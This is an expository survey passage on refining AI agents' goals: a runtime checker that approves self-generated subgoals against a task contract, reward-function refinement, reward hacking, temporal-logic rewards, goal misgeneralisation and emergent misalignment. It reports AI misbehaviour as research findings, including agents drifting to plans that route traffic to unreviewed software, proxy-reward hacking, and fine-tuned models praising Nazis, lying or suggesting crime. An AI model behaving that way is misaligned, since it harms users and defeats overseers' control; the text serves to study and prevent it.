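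Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove that no list of permitted actions can replace a record of what has happened. Suppose an agent may perform action a or action b, but not a followed by b. The permitted traces are then

L = {⟨⟩, ⟨a⟩, ⟨b⟩}

where ⟨⟩ is the empty trace. When the agent proposes b, a checker that sees only b and a fixed list must give the same answer whether or not a has happened. If it says yes, it admits the forbidden trace ⟨a, b⟩. If it says no, it blocks ⟨b⟩, which is permitted.

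Progent can change its list between calls, so the language model could remove b once the agent has performed a. But the inclusion test doesn't require this, because an unchanged list also counts as a narrowing.

### A task contract for subgoals

Zhu and Wang's October 2026 preprint is about agents that work on long tasks. Such an agent divides its task into subgoals, replaces a subgoal that fails and hands others to helper agents. Each of these changes is a goal revision that the agent writes itself. Zhu and Wang require every new subgoal to refine what is left of the original task, and a separate program checks this before the subgoal takes effect.

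The check starts from a task contract, which the person in charge has to approve. Besides identifying the task and its initial state, the contract has five parts:

- L, the permitted traces. If a trace is in L, so is every beginning of it.
- B, the forbidden states.
- Q, the success condition that must hold when the agent closes the task.
- R, the resources the agent may use, such as particular accounts.
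- O, the obligations it still has to meet, such as recording a review.

Once the agent has acted, only some of the traces in L are still relevant. If t is the trace so far, the remaining permitted traces are

t⁻¹L = {u : t followed by u is in L}

Earlier, this construction showed why a €300 cap came too late for an assistant that had already paid €400. Here, the checker uses it to determine what a new subgoal may still do.

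In Zhu and Wang's main example, an agent is diagnosing a failed software deployment. It may perform three actions:

- *select* chooses a version of the software that nobody has reviewed.
- *record* records a review of that version.
- *route* sends the company's live traffic to whichever version is selected.

The contract permits *select* and *route* individually, but it forbids the state in which live traffic goes to an unreviewed version. Doing both is therefore forbidden unless a review comes first.

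Suppose the agent has performed *select*, and each action can happen at most once. The remaining permitted traces are

t⁻¹L = {⟨⟩, ⟨record⟩, ⟨record, route⟩}

The agent now revises its plan. In one version, it adds a subgoal to record the review before routing the traffic. Every trace of this plan is in t⁻¹L. In the other version, the agent leaves out the review and changes its success condition to "the live site responds". That plan's traces are {⟨⟩, ⟨route⟩}, and ⟨route⟩ is not in t⁻¹L, so the checker denies the change.

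A list of permitted actions would let both plans run, because *route* is on it. A tool-call monitor that records the session, such as ContrAgent, could stop the second plan when the agent tries to route the traffic. Zhu and Wang's checker stops it earlier, when the agent proposes the plan. A check on the final state alone would report the problem only after the live site had started running unreviewed software.

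Even if the language model managed the permissions perfectly, Progent's test would require approval for routing after a review, which the original task always permitted. After *select*, the model would remove *route* from the list, which is a narrowing. After the review, it would have to put *route* back, which is an expansion and needs approval. Comparing traces avoids this because L already includes the permission to route later.

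### The conditions on a new subgoal

Let K be the set of everything the agent might do if the change takes effect, including both the subgoal and the rest of the work on its parent, the goal that it helps to achieve. Let Kₚ be what the parent still permits. The main condition is

K ⊆ Kₚ ∩ t⁻¹L

So a subgoal must stay within its parent as well as within the original task. The other conditions cover the remaining parts of the contract:

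| Part of the contract | Condition | A change that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | No beginning of a trace in K can reach one | Route traffic before the review |
| Resources | The subgoal uses nothing outside its parent's resources or the task's | Repair every account instead of one |
| Obligations | All the parent's unmet obligations carry over, except those with evidence that the agent has met them | Drop the review from a new plan |
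| Success | Whenever the subgoal and the parent's remaining work are finished, the parent's success condition holds | Accept "the live site responds" |

The success condition corresponds to strengthening a postcondition. The rule on obligations is stricter than ordinary refinement, because a subgoal may not add obligations either.

The agent must also show that its proposal is based on current information. If the company's rules or a relevant fact have changed since the checker last approved the plan, the checker suspends the task until it has rechecked the plan. If the checker cannot decide, perhaps because an observation is missing, it returns *Indeterminate* and the agent may not go ahead.

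After a subgoal is approved, the system still checks each action that affects the outside world before it happens. The action must be a permitted next step for the current subgoal and for every goal above it. For each of these goals, the system then replaces the set of traces with the traces that remain after the action.

Subgoals that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, one helper agent's subgoal might be to select a version, and another's to route the traffic. Approving a new subgoal therefore makes earlier approvals of its siblings out of date. To have both active at once, the agent must request joint approval, and the checker examines every order in which their actions could occur. In this case, it would find the harmful sequence ⟨select, route⟩ and deny the request.

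The person in charge can still widen the task, for example by permitting unreviewed software on the live site. That creates a new contract and starts a new execution. Zhu and Wang's check doesn't compare the new contract with the old one, so the company would have to compare the two sets L separately to find out whether the change permits anything new.

### What Zhu and Wang prove

The main theorem is that an agent under this system always stays within the original task, meaning that its trace is in L, none of its actions leads to a forbidden state, and no subgoal gains resources or loses an unmet obligation. The proof goes through the agent's steps one at a time. For the traces, it starts from the assumption that t is in L and that t followed by any trace in K is also in L.

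1. If the agent performs an action e that begins some trace in K, then t followed by e is in L. Any trace u that remains satisfies "e followed by u is in K", so t followed by e and then u is also in L. The supposition therefore holds after the action.
2. If the agent changes a subgoal, t stays the same. The new K is a subset of t⁻¹L, so the supposition still holds.

Since the supposition is true at the start, it is true throughout. The argument for forbidden states is similar.

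The theorem depends on eight assumptions, which come down to four requirements:

- Every action that matters goes through the system, which carries out exactly the action it checked.
- The model of the world covers everything the actions can do, and K leaves out nothing that a subgoal might lead to.
- The checker works correctly, and no change in the rules or facts can slip in between the check and the action.
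- The initial plan satisfies the contract, and the task has one contract and one person in charge.

The second requirement is a form of adequacy, which no proof about the contract can establish. If the deployment tool can send live traffic to a new version as a side effect of *select*, and the model omits this, the checker will approve a harmful action. The system also can't prevent or reverse forbidden states that somebody else causes. It can only stop the agent from acting on an outdated approval.

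A second theorem shows that if the agent meets its obligations and closes the whole task, the contract's success condition holds. The agent therefore can't close the task by substituting an easier target. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever finish, since an agent that never acts also stays within L.

If the sets of states, actions and traces are all finite, the checker always reaches a decision and approves exactly the changes that satisfy the conditions. In larger domains, it could use an approximation that includes everything the agent might do and perhaps some things it can't. If every trace in the approximation is safe, so are the real ones, and a more precise approximation will never overturn that proof. A rough approximation may contain an unsafe trace that could not really occur, in which case the checker must return *Indeterminate*. Using an approximation therefore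 blocks some useful plans but doesn't allow harmful ones.

### Results on 96 cases

Zhu and Wang built a prototype and tested it on 48 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair have the same contract, starting state and tools, but differ in whether the agent's change of plan stays within the task (benign) or goes outside it (drifted). The prototype completed all 48 benign cases and stopped all 48 drifted ones, denying 43 and suspending 5 until the agent obtained a new approval. In 38 of the drifted cases, it stopped the agent before any action had affected the outside world.

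Zhu and Wang ran simpler checks on the same cases. Every check let all 48 benign cases finish, so the differences are in the drifted ones:

| Check | Drifted cases stopped | Drifted cases that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 33 |
| List of actions and resources for each subgoal | 9 | 33 |
| Inspection of the final state | 4 | 33 |
| Comparison of whole traces | 37 | 0 |
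| All the conditions together | 48 | 0 |

Comparing whole traces was enough to avoid every forbidden state. The 11 cases it missed broke the contract in other ways. In five, the subgoal used resources outside its scope. In another five, the approval was out of date, and in the last, the agent had not supplied the evidence for a joint approval. If traces recorded the resources each action used, trace inclusion could presumably catch the first five, so how much the extra conditions add depends partly on what the traces record.

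Zhu and Wang ran these tests themselves and reported them in a preprint. They wrote the contracts, the changes of plan and the expected decisions, and took the outline of half the pairs from public benchmarks. No language model proposed any of the subgoals, and the tests cover only finite domains with one person in charge. A perfect score therefore shows that the prototype implements its definition correctly, but the tests don't measure how often real agents propose subgoals outside their task, or how many sensible plans the checker would refuse because the contract's author had not thought of them.

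Zhu and Wang provide some evidence that the separate conditions are necessary. In a small model of the system with 340 reachable states, they introduced 13 defects one at a time, such as ignoring the order of actions or letting a subgoal drop an obligation. Each defect led to a violation that the complete version prevents. They also ran 16 of the cases through the tool-calling software of two public benchmarks, and every decision in the 32 runs matched the prototype's.

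The checks were fast on small plans. With four possible ways to continue, approving a subgoal took a median of 0.17 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor. With 256 ways, the most the prototype accepts, it took 23.5 milliseconds. Both times are short compared with a language model's usual response time.

Joint approvals reach the limit sooner, because the number of possible orders grows so quickly. Two independent subgoals with ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ actions can interleave in

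(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)! / (ℓ₁! ℓ₂!)

ways. If each has five different actions in a fixed order, there are 252 combined orders, just within the limit of 256. With six actions each there are 924, so the prototype answers *Indeterminate* and the agent has to finish one subgoal before starting the other, or specify more of the order in advance. Zhu and Wang suggest that larger systems use solvers or methods that treat equivalent orders as one, but they have not built such a version.

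## Goals expressed as reward functions

All the tests so far require a goal that permits some behaviours and forbids others. A reward function only scores each step and forbids nothing, so we have to decide which behaviours its scores permit before we can ask whether a new reward function permits anything new.

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action, sometimes by choosing at random. Its value J(π) is the total reward that an agent following the policy π can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less. Let F be the set of feasible policies, meaning those that respect any hard limits, such as a price cap. There are then three sets that one could compare:

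- the feasible policies, F
- the policies above a threshold, {π ∈ F : J(π) ≥ c}
- the optimal policies, {π ∈ F : J(π) ≥ J(π') for every π' in F}

Inclusion gives the same kind of guarantee for policies as it did for behaviours. If every optimal policy under the old goal spends at most €400 per order on average, and every optimal policy under the new goal is also optimal under the old one, then the new optimal policies stay within that limit too. Inclusion between sets of optimal policies preserves a limit on an average because an average is a property of a single policy, whereas refinement between sets of behaviours could break such a limit.

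Suppose the purchasing assistant must buy one of three desks and wants the highest quality:

| Price | Quality | Cap of €500 | Cap of €300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | 3 | feasible | feasible, optimal |
| €400 | 9 | feasible, optimal | not feasible |
| €600 | 10 | not feasible | not feasible |

Lowering the cap shrinks the feasible set from two desks to one, so the new goal refines the old one in that sense. But the optimal choice changes from the €400 desk to the €200 desk, which was not optimal before. If the company cares only about what the assistant may spend, the relevant comparison is between the feasible sets. Only comparing the optimal choices shows the loss to an employee who was counting on the best desk under €500.

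### Which revisions shrink which set

Raising the threshold from c to c' can only shrink the set of policies that meet it, because a policy that scores at least c' also scores at least c. With no price cap, raising the minimum quality from 9 to 10 removes the €400 desk and leaves the €600 one. With a cap of €500, the same change leaves no desks, so feasibility again needs a separate check.

Adding a second objective that only breaks ties shrinks the set of optimal policies. The assistant finds the best policies under the old reward, then uses the second objective to choose among them, so it can't choose a policy from outside the old set. If two desks have a quality of 9, the revised assistant buys the one that arrives sooner.

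A new hard constraint replaces F with a smaller set F'. Whether the new optima are among the old ones depends on whether any old optimum survives:

1. If an old optimum is in F', the best value available hasn't changed. Every new optimum has that value and is also in F, so it was already optimal.
2. If no old optimum is in F', every new optimum is a policy that used to be second best or worse.

A cap of €450 would have kept the €400 desk and left the optimum alone. The cap of €300 removes it.

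| Revision | Feasible set | Set above a fixed threshold | Optimal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | unchanged | can only shrink | unchanged |
| Break ties by a second objective | unchanged | unchanged | can only shrink |
| Add a hard constraint | can only shrink | can only shrink | shrinks or stays the same if an old optimum survives |
| Subtract a penalty from the reward | unchanged | can only shrink | may gain policies |
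| Replace a constraint with a penalty | grows | may gain policies | may gain policies |

The third column assumes a fixed threshold. If the goal is to be within one point of the best available desk, the threshold falls when the best desk becomes unavailable. Under the €300 cap, the €200 desk would then qualify, although it was six points short before.

### Penalties in place of constraints

Now suppose the company replaces the €500 cap with a penalty of 0.005 points for each euro above €500. The €600 desk scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and the €400 desk scores 9, so the assistant buys the €600 desk, which the old goal forbade. The revision loosens the goal, even though the new reward still uses €500 as a threshold.

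A penalty above 0.01 per euro would restore the old choice, since the €600 desk would then score less than 9. But the penalty needed depends on what is for sale. If a €600 desk of quality 30 were available, the penalty would have to exceed 0.21 per euro. The cap works without anyone knowing the offers in advance.

Whether a penalty stops overspending depends on its shape as well as its size. Suppose that, near the cap, every extra euro buys 0.01 points of quality. A penalty of ρ per euro stops all overspending once ρ is above 0.01. If the penalty is instead ρ times the square of the overspend x, the assistant gains 0.01x − ρx², which is positive for small x whatever ρ is. The best overspend is then 0.01/(2ρ), which is €50 when ρ is 0.0001 and €5 when it is 0.001, but never zero. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, states that smooth penalties such as the quadratic typically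 match a constraint exactly only as the coefficient grows without limit, and that only some penalties with a kink can match it at a finite coefficient. Large coefficients also make training noisier and can make the agent too cautious.

Another common substitute is a weight on the price itself. If the middle desk's quality is 5 instead of 9, the three desks score 3, 5 and 10, and the assistant buys the €400 desk under the €500 cap. With a reward of quality minus w times price, it prefers that desk to the €200 one only if w is below 0.01, and to the €600 one only if w is above 0.025, so no weight selects it. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) states more generally that varying the weights in a sum can recover only trade-offs on the convex hull of the achievable ones. The €400 desk lies inside the hull because a coin toss between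 the other two has the same average price but a higher average quality, 6.5.

Developers often train agents under a constraint on average cost. With the original quality scores and an average limit of €500, the best policy buys the €600 desk half the time and the €400 desk the other half. Its average quality is 9.5, and half its orders break the old cap. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) sets out three ways to treat a requirement in heating and cooling control:

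- Give violations a fixed weight in the reward.
- Raise that weight during training for as long as the average violation exceeds a limit. This constrains the average and leaves individual steps free.
- Before each action takes effect, replace it with one from the set of actions that a model predicts will meet the requirement.

Of these, only the last removes actions from the feasible set, and it removes the right ones only if the model predicts correctly.

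### Putting one objective strictly first

Some requirements shouldn't be traded for any gain in quality. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. They prove that no single score can represent this preference. Suppose a company gives a dangerous desk a score of −1,000. An assistant that can gain one point of quality by accepting a 1 in 2,000 chance of a dangerous desk will do so, because the risk lowers its expected score by only about half a point. A larger penalty reduces the chance the assistant will accept, but never to zero.

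Two scores compared in order are enough. The first is the probability of safety, and the second, which matters only when the first is tied, is the expected reward given safety. This order is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. Shakerinava and colleagues compare penalties, constraints and the lexicographic method for planning a path past an unsafe region. A penalty or a constraint that tolerates some risk can lead to a shortcut through the region, while the lexicographic method and a zero-tolerance constraint lead to a path around it. When no path is perfectly safe, the lexicographic method picks the safest one, but no path satisfies a zero-tolerance constraint.

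If a revision ranks a new objective below the old reward, the objective only breaks ties, so the new optima are among the old ones. An objective ranked above the old reward can replace all of the old optima. For example, if the company ranks supplier risk above quality, and the €200 desk comes from the least risky supplier, the assistant will buy that desk, which has quality 3. The company may well want this, even though the desk was not optimal under the old reward.

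A company with only one score could try to imitate a tie-break on delivery time by giving it a small weight. Suppose one desk has quality 9 and arrives in two days, and another has quality 8.6 and arrives in one. If each day of waiting subtracts 0.1 points, the better desk scores higher, 8.8 to 8.5. If each day subtracts 0.5 points, the other desk scores higher, 8.1 to 8, and the company would choose a desk that the old goal ruled out. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single score may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. They also caution that objectives that truly can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

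### Rewards that change without changing the optimum

Developers often use reward shaping, which means adding rewards for intermediate progress, because an agent that gets no reward until the end of a task learns slowly. Careless reward shaping changes the goal. For example, an assistant that earns two points each time it collects quotes might collect them repeatedly and never buy a desk.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a theorem from 1999 by Ng and colleagues about a form of shaping that avoids this. The developer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. With discount factor γ, a move from s to s' earns the extra reward

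γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the first term:

Σₜ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀)

Every policy starting from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies and the optimal set stay the same. The set of policies above a threshold also stays the same if the developer moves the threshold by that amount.

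Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is 2 once the assistant has the quotes and 0 at the start and the end. Collecting the quotes earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The next move, to the end or back to the start, earns −2, which is worth −1.8 after discounting, so the assistant gains nothing by repeating the loop.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that if a task ends, the potential has to be zero in every final state. Suppose the developer gave "order placed" a potential of 5 and "declined" a potential of 0. An order on the second step would then earn an extra 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 points that no later step would cancel, and the assistant might buy a desk it should have turned down.

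Conversely, without assumptions about the environment or the original reward, no other form of added reward for transitions is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, apart from rescaling. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that in 2015 researchers published a method for converting any reward into potential form, which others later showed can alter the optimal policy. Even correct shaping changes how an agent learns, so two neural networks, one trained with shaping and one without, may end up with different policies if training stops before either reaches the optimum.

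### Hackable pairs and simplifications

A stricter comparison looks at the whole ranking of policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they disagree about some pair of policies, so that

J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π')

Developers may train an agent on a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward they want it to maximize. If the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, a change in the agent's behavior can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward.

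Omitting terms from a reward can make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that omits the kitchen is unhackable, but one that also omits the bedroom is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Dropping terms from a reward shortens it, which is different from narrowing the goal.

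They also define an asymmetric relation. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ if it merges some distinctions that R₁ makes and changes nothing else:

- If J₁(π) < J₁(π'), then J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π').
- If J₁(π) = J₁(π'), then J₂(π) = J₂(π').
- At least one pair that R₁ distinguishes is tied under R₂.

They call R₁, the more detailed reward, a refinement of R₂, and for optimal policies this agrees with refinement as set inclusion. Let R₂ be the old goal and R₁ the new one, and take any policy π that is optimal under R₁. No other policy has a higher value under R₁, so by the first two conditions none has a higher value under R₂ either. So π was already optimal under the old goal. Revising in the other direction, from the detailed reward to the simple one, generally loosens the goal.

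Suppose the old reward gave both the €400 and the €600 desk a quality of 9, and the company corrects the €600 desk's score to 10. There is no price cap.

| Policy | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy the €200 desk | 3 | 3 |
| Always buy the €400 desk | 9 | 9 |
| Always buy the €600 desk | 9 | 10 |
| Buy the €600 desk 90% of the time and the €200 desk 10% | 8.4 | 9.3 |

For the first three policies, the old reward is a simplification of the new one. This no longer holds when the last policy is included, because the new reward ranks that policy above always buying the €400 desk, while the old reward ranks it below.

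Skalse and colleagues prove that when the comparison covers all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state. Changing a stochastic policy can shift these frequencies in any direction, so unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other.

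Even when a pair of rewards is hackable, every policy that is optimal under one can also be optimal under the other. In the table, the only optimal policy under the new reward is always to buy the €600 desk. That policy was also optimal under the old reward, as were always buying the €400 desk and any mixture of the two. The adjustments used in the proof are possible in the interior of the set of policies, but some are impossible at an optimum, because an assistant can't buy the €600 desk more than 100% of the time. Two rewards can therefore rank worse policies differently and still share an optimal one.

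The impossibility result does not hold for finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment. For these sets, a reward function almost always has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail in this theorem, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line. The paper also extends the impossibility result to an agent's model of its environment. If two models lead to different rankings over the set of all policies, and neither makes every policy equally good, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Updating the assistant's predictions about suppliers can therefore reorder its choices even if the reward stays the same.

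Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict, since a hackable pair of reward functions need not lead to hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a weaker form of unhackability that covers only the two policies that matter, a trusted reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the repaired reward. If the optimal policy beats the reference policy under the repaired reward, it is at least as good under the true reward.

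### Translating temporal logic into rewards

Engineers often have a goal written in temporal logic and want to use standard reinforcement learning to achieve it. They then have to replace the formula with a reward function, which is itself a goal revision. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a policy under a formula as the probability that its behaviour satisfies the formula. They call a translation optimality preserving if

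optimal policies for the reward ⊆ optimal policies for the formula

So the reward has to refine the formula in the sense of optimal sets. This must hold for any probabilities in the environment, because the agent starts without knowing them.

Discounted rewards can't meet this condition even for a goal as simple as "the desk eventually arrives". Suppose the assistant earns one point on delivery, with a discount factor of 0.99 per day. A quick supplier delivers tomorrow with probability 0.5 and otherwise never, so its expected reward is 0.495. A slow supplier delivers each day with probability p until the desk arrives, which makes eventual delivery certain. If p is 0.1, the slow supplier's expected reward is 0.91, and the assistant rightly chooses it. If p is 0.001, the expected reward is only 0.09, and the assistant chooses the supplier that fails half the time. A discount factor closer to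 1 would correct this case but fail for a smaller p. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one that depends on everything the agent has done, works for every p. The same is true of safety goals.

Averaging the reward over an endless run solves the problem for both kinds of goal. The assistant earns one point for every day after the desk arrives. The average approaches 1 if the desk ever arrives, however late, and is 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of delivery. For a safety goal, the assistant earns one point a day until the first violation and nothing afterwards.

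These rewards need a memory of whether the desk has arrived or a violation has occurred. A reward function with finite memory is called a reward machine. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that memory is sometimes necessary, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, one visit doesn't change the average reward over an endless run, so a car that never visits scores just as well.

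For goals such as "check the price list again and again, for ever", Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine works in all environments if its only input is whether each step includes a check. Such a machine must give more reward for constant checking than for none. But an assistant that checks very rarely, yet never stops, satisfies the goal and gets almost as little reward as one that never checks. An assistant that checks constantly but has a small chance of breaking down for good gets more reward, even though it is less likely to satisfy the goal. They leave open whether a machine built for the states and actions of one particular environment could do better.

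The 2024 paper answers that it can, for every goal in linear temporal logic. Its reward machine records which transitions the agent has seen. It gives one point per step while the agent keeps to a fixed routine that, judging by those transitions, will satisfy the goal forever. How often the routine includes a check no longer matters. The drawback is that the machine can be exponentially large. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds a lower-priority objective, so that the agent seeks the highest average reward among policies that satisfy the temporal goal. The added objective only breaks ties, so the exact optima of the combined objective are also optimal for the temporal goal alone. The result covers goals that no finite beginning can spoil.

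### Nearly optimal policies

Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. Even if every optimal policy under the new reward is also optimal under the old one, a policy that falls slightly short under the new reward can fall far short under the old. Suppose the old reward gives the €400 desk 9 points and the €200 desk 3, and the new reward gives them 1 and 0.99. The €400 desk is the only optimum under both. An assistant that buys the €200 desk falls 0.01 points short of the best score under the new reward, but 6 points short under the old.

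Here the company could demand a smaller margin, such as 0.005. Alur and colleagues call a translation robust if, for every acceptable shortfall under the formula, some margin under the reward is small enough to ensure it. They prove that no robust translation exists from safety goals to discounted rewards if each step of the translated task uses at most a fixed number of steps of the original.

Safety goals can be hard to express as discounted rewards because tiny probabilities can determine which policy is best. Suppose an assistant that works indefinitely must never pay a fraudulent invoice. It can stay with its present supplier or switch to another, which has a 50% chance of sending a fraudulent invoice immediately and is otherwise always honest. If the present supplier is perfectly honest, staying is safe. If the present supplier has a one in a million chance of sending a fraudulent invoice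 each day, staying eventually leads to fraud, so switching is better. This difference barely changes the discounted reward, because discounting gives almost no weight to days so far ahead. Policies that are nearly optimal under the discounted reward in one case are therefore nearly optimal in the other, even though the safety goal requires opposite choices.

The average-reward translation from 2024 avoids this, because average rewards are as sensitive to tiny probabilities as the formulas are. Let r(π) be a policy's average reward and p(π) its probability of satisfying the formula. The paper proves that r(π) ≤ p(π) for every policy and that r and p have the same maximum. So if r(π) is within ε of that maximum, p(π) is too. Inclusion therefore holds for both optimal and nearly optimal policies.

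An agent still has to find such a policy, and the sensitivity makes that hard. Alur and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability for every safety goal within a number of attempts that depends only on the size of the problem and the accuracy required. The assistant could watch its supplier for years without seeing the one-in-a-million invoice. The 2024 paper proves the weaker result that its algorithm eventually settles on optimal policies. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives an eventual guarantee by a more direct method for goals of reaching some state, and notes that any algorithm for such goals yields one for temporal logic in general. The number of attempts can be bounded if the developer knows certain facts about the environment, such as its smallest transition probability, but developers usually don't know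 them.

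## Narrower instructions and learned behaviour

An assistant that never encounters a fraudulent invoice in training can't learn how to respond to one. Every trained system learns from a limited set of cases, so three things that sound alike can differ:

- The **written objective** is what the company says it wants, whether as a formula, a reward function or a document.
- The **training signal** is the set of scores or model answers that developers derive from the objective for particular cases.
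- The **learned behaviour** is what the trained system does, in those cases and in all others.

A refinement proof (S' ⊆ S) covers only the written objectives, so the company also needs T ⊆ S', where T is the set of behaviours the assistant can produce. Training checks T ⊆ S' only on a sample of requests. If the assistant gets a perfect score on the sample, its behaviours on those requests are in S', but its behaviour on other requests depends on how it generalises.

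Suppose the company lowers the price cap to €300 and retrains the assistant on requests for which every offer comes from an approved supplier. The assistant could learn either of two rules:

| Offers | "Buy the cheapest approved item" | "Buy the cheapest item" |
|---|---|---|
| In training: approved €200, approved €280 | €200 | €200 |
| In use: approved €290, unapproved €250 | €290 | €250 |

Both rules get the maximum score in training. The proof that the €300 goal refines the €500 goal is correct, but an assistant that has learned the second rule violates both goals.

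### Agents that learned a different goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned points only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

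Counting successes can hide a failure of this kind. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than any pursuit of the coin.

A narrower objective wouldn't necessarily have helped. Suppose the designers had first rewarded the agent for reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and then only for reaching the coin. The new goal refines the old one. But in the training levels the coin is at the end, so the agent would receive practically the same rewards under both goals, and the change would not train it to behave differently.

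Sometimes the training signal doesn't settle which goal the designers meant. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

The same thing can happen with a language model that learns from examples in its instructions. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. The instructions told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. When the expression was 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" The model followed the rule "ask at least one question first", which fitted the examples as well as the written instruction did.

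Shah and colleagues say that a behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as achieving that goal, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. Several goals may therefore fit everything an agent has done so far, and testers cannot infer a single permitted set to compare with the written one. These early experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how common it is, because the researchers deliberately constructed most of the situations.

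### Narrow training with broad effects

In the game experiments, training left some cases open. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training on one task can also change a system's conduct in unrelated cases where it had been acceptable before. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with Python code, and the assistant supplied insecure code without a warning, although the user had not asked for it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

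Two control models did not show the effect. One was fine-tuned on secure code, and the other on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Fine-tuning on insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to produce the effect in these tests.

The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

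The frame of a specification statement limits what may change, but fine-tuning has no equivalent. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for every answer, so a revision that mentions only code can also affect medical advice. A reviewer who compared the old and new instructions about code would have no reason to check the medical advice.

A goal of writing insecure code does not refine an ordinary assistant's goal, so these experiments don't show that adding a sensible restriction makes a model malicious. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, give some reason to doubt that it does. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in eight further fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. After training on bad car advice, for instance, the model suggested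 that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers had a similar effect, although a reward gives the model much less information than an example answer does. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found some loss of alignment even after harmless fine-tuning on secure code.

To separate these causes, the researchers compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and used another model to score the completions. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both of two training runs, while three showed it in one run and seven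 in neither. The effect was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o also showed it, with a rise of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception.

### Competing explanations and partial remedies

Researchers still disagree about why the effect occurs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona latent in the model, the model infers an intention from its training data, or the training process favours broad changes.

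Wang and colleagues support the first. They decomposed GPT-4o's internal activity into many components and found one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

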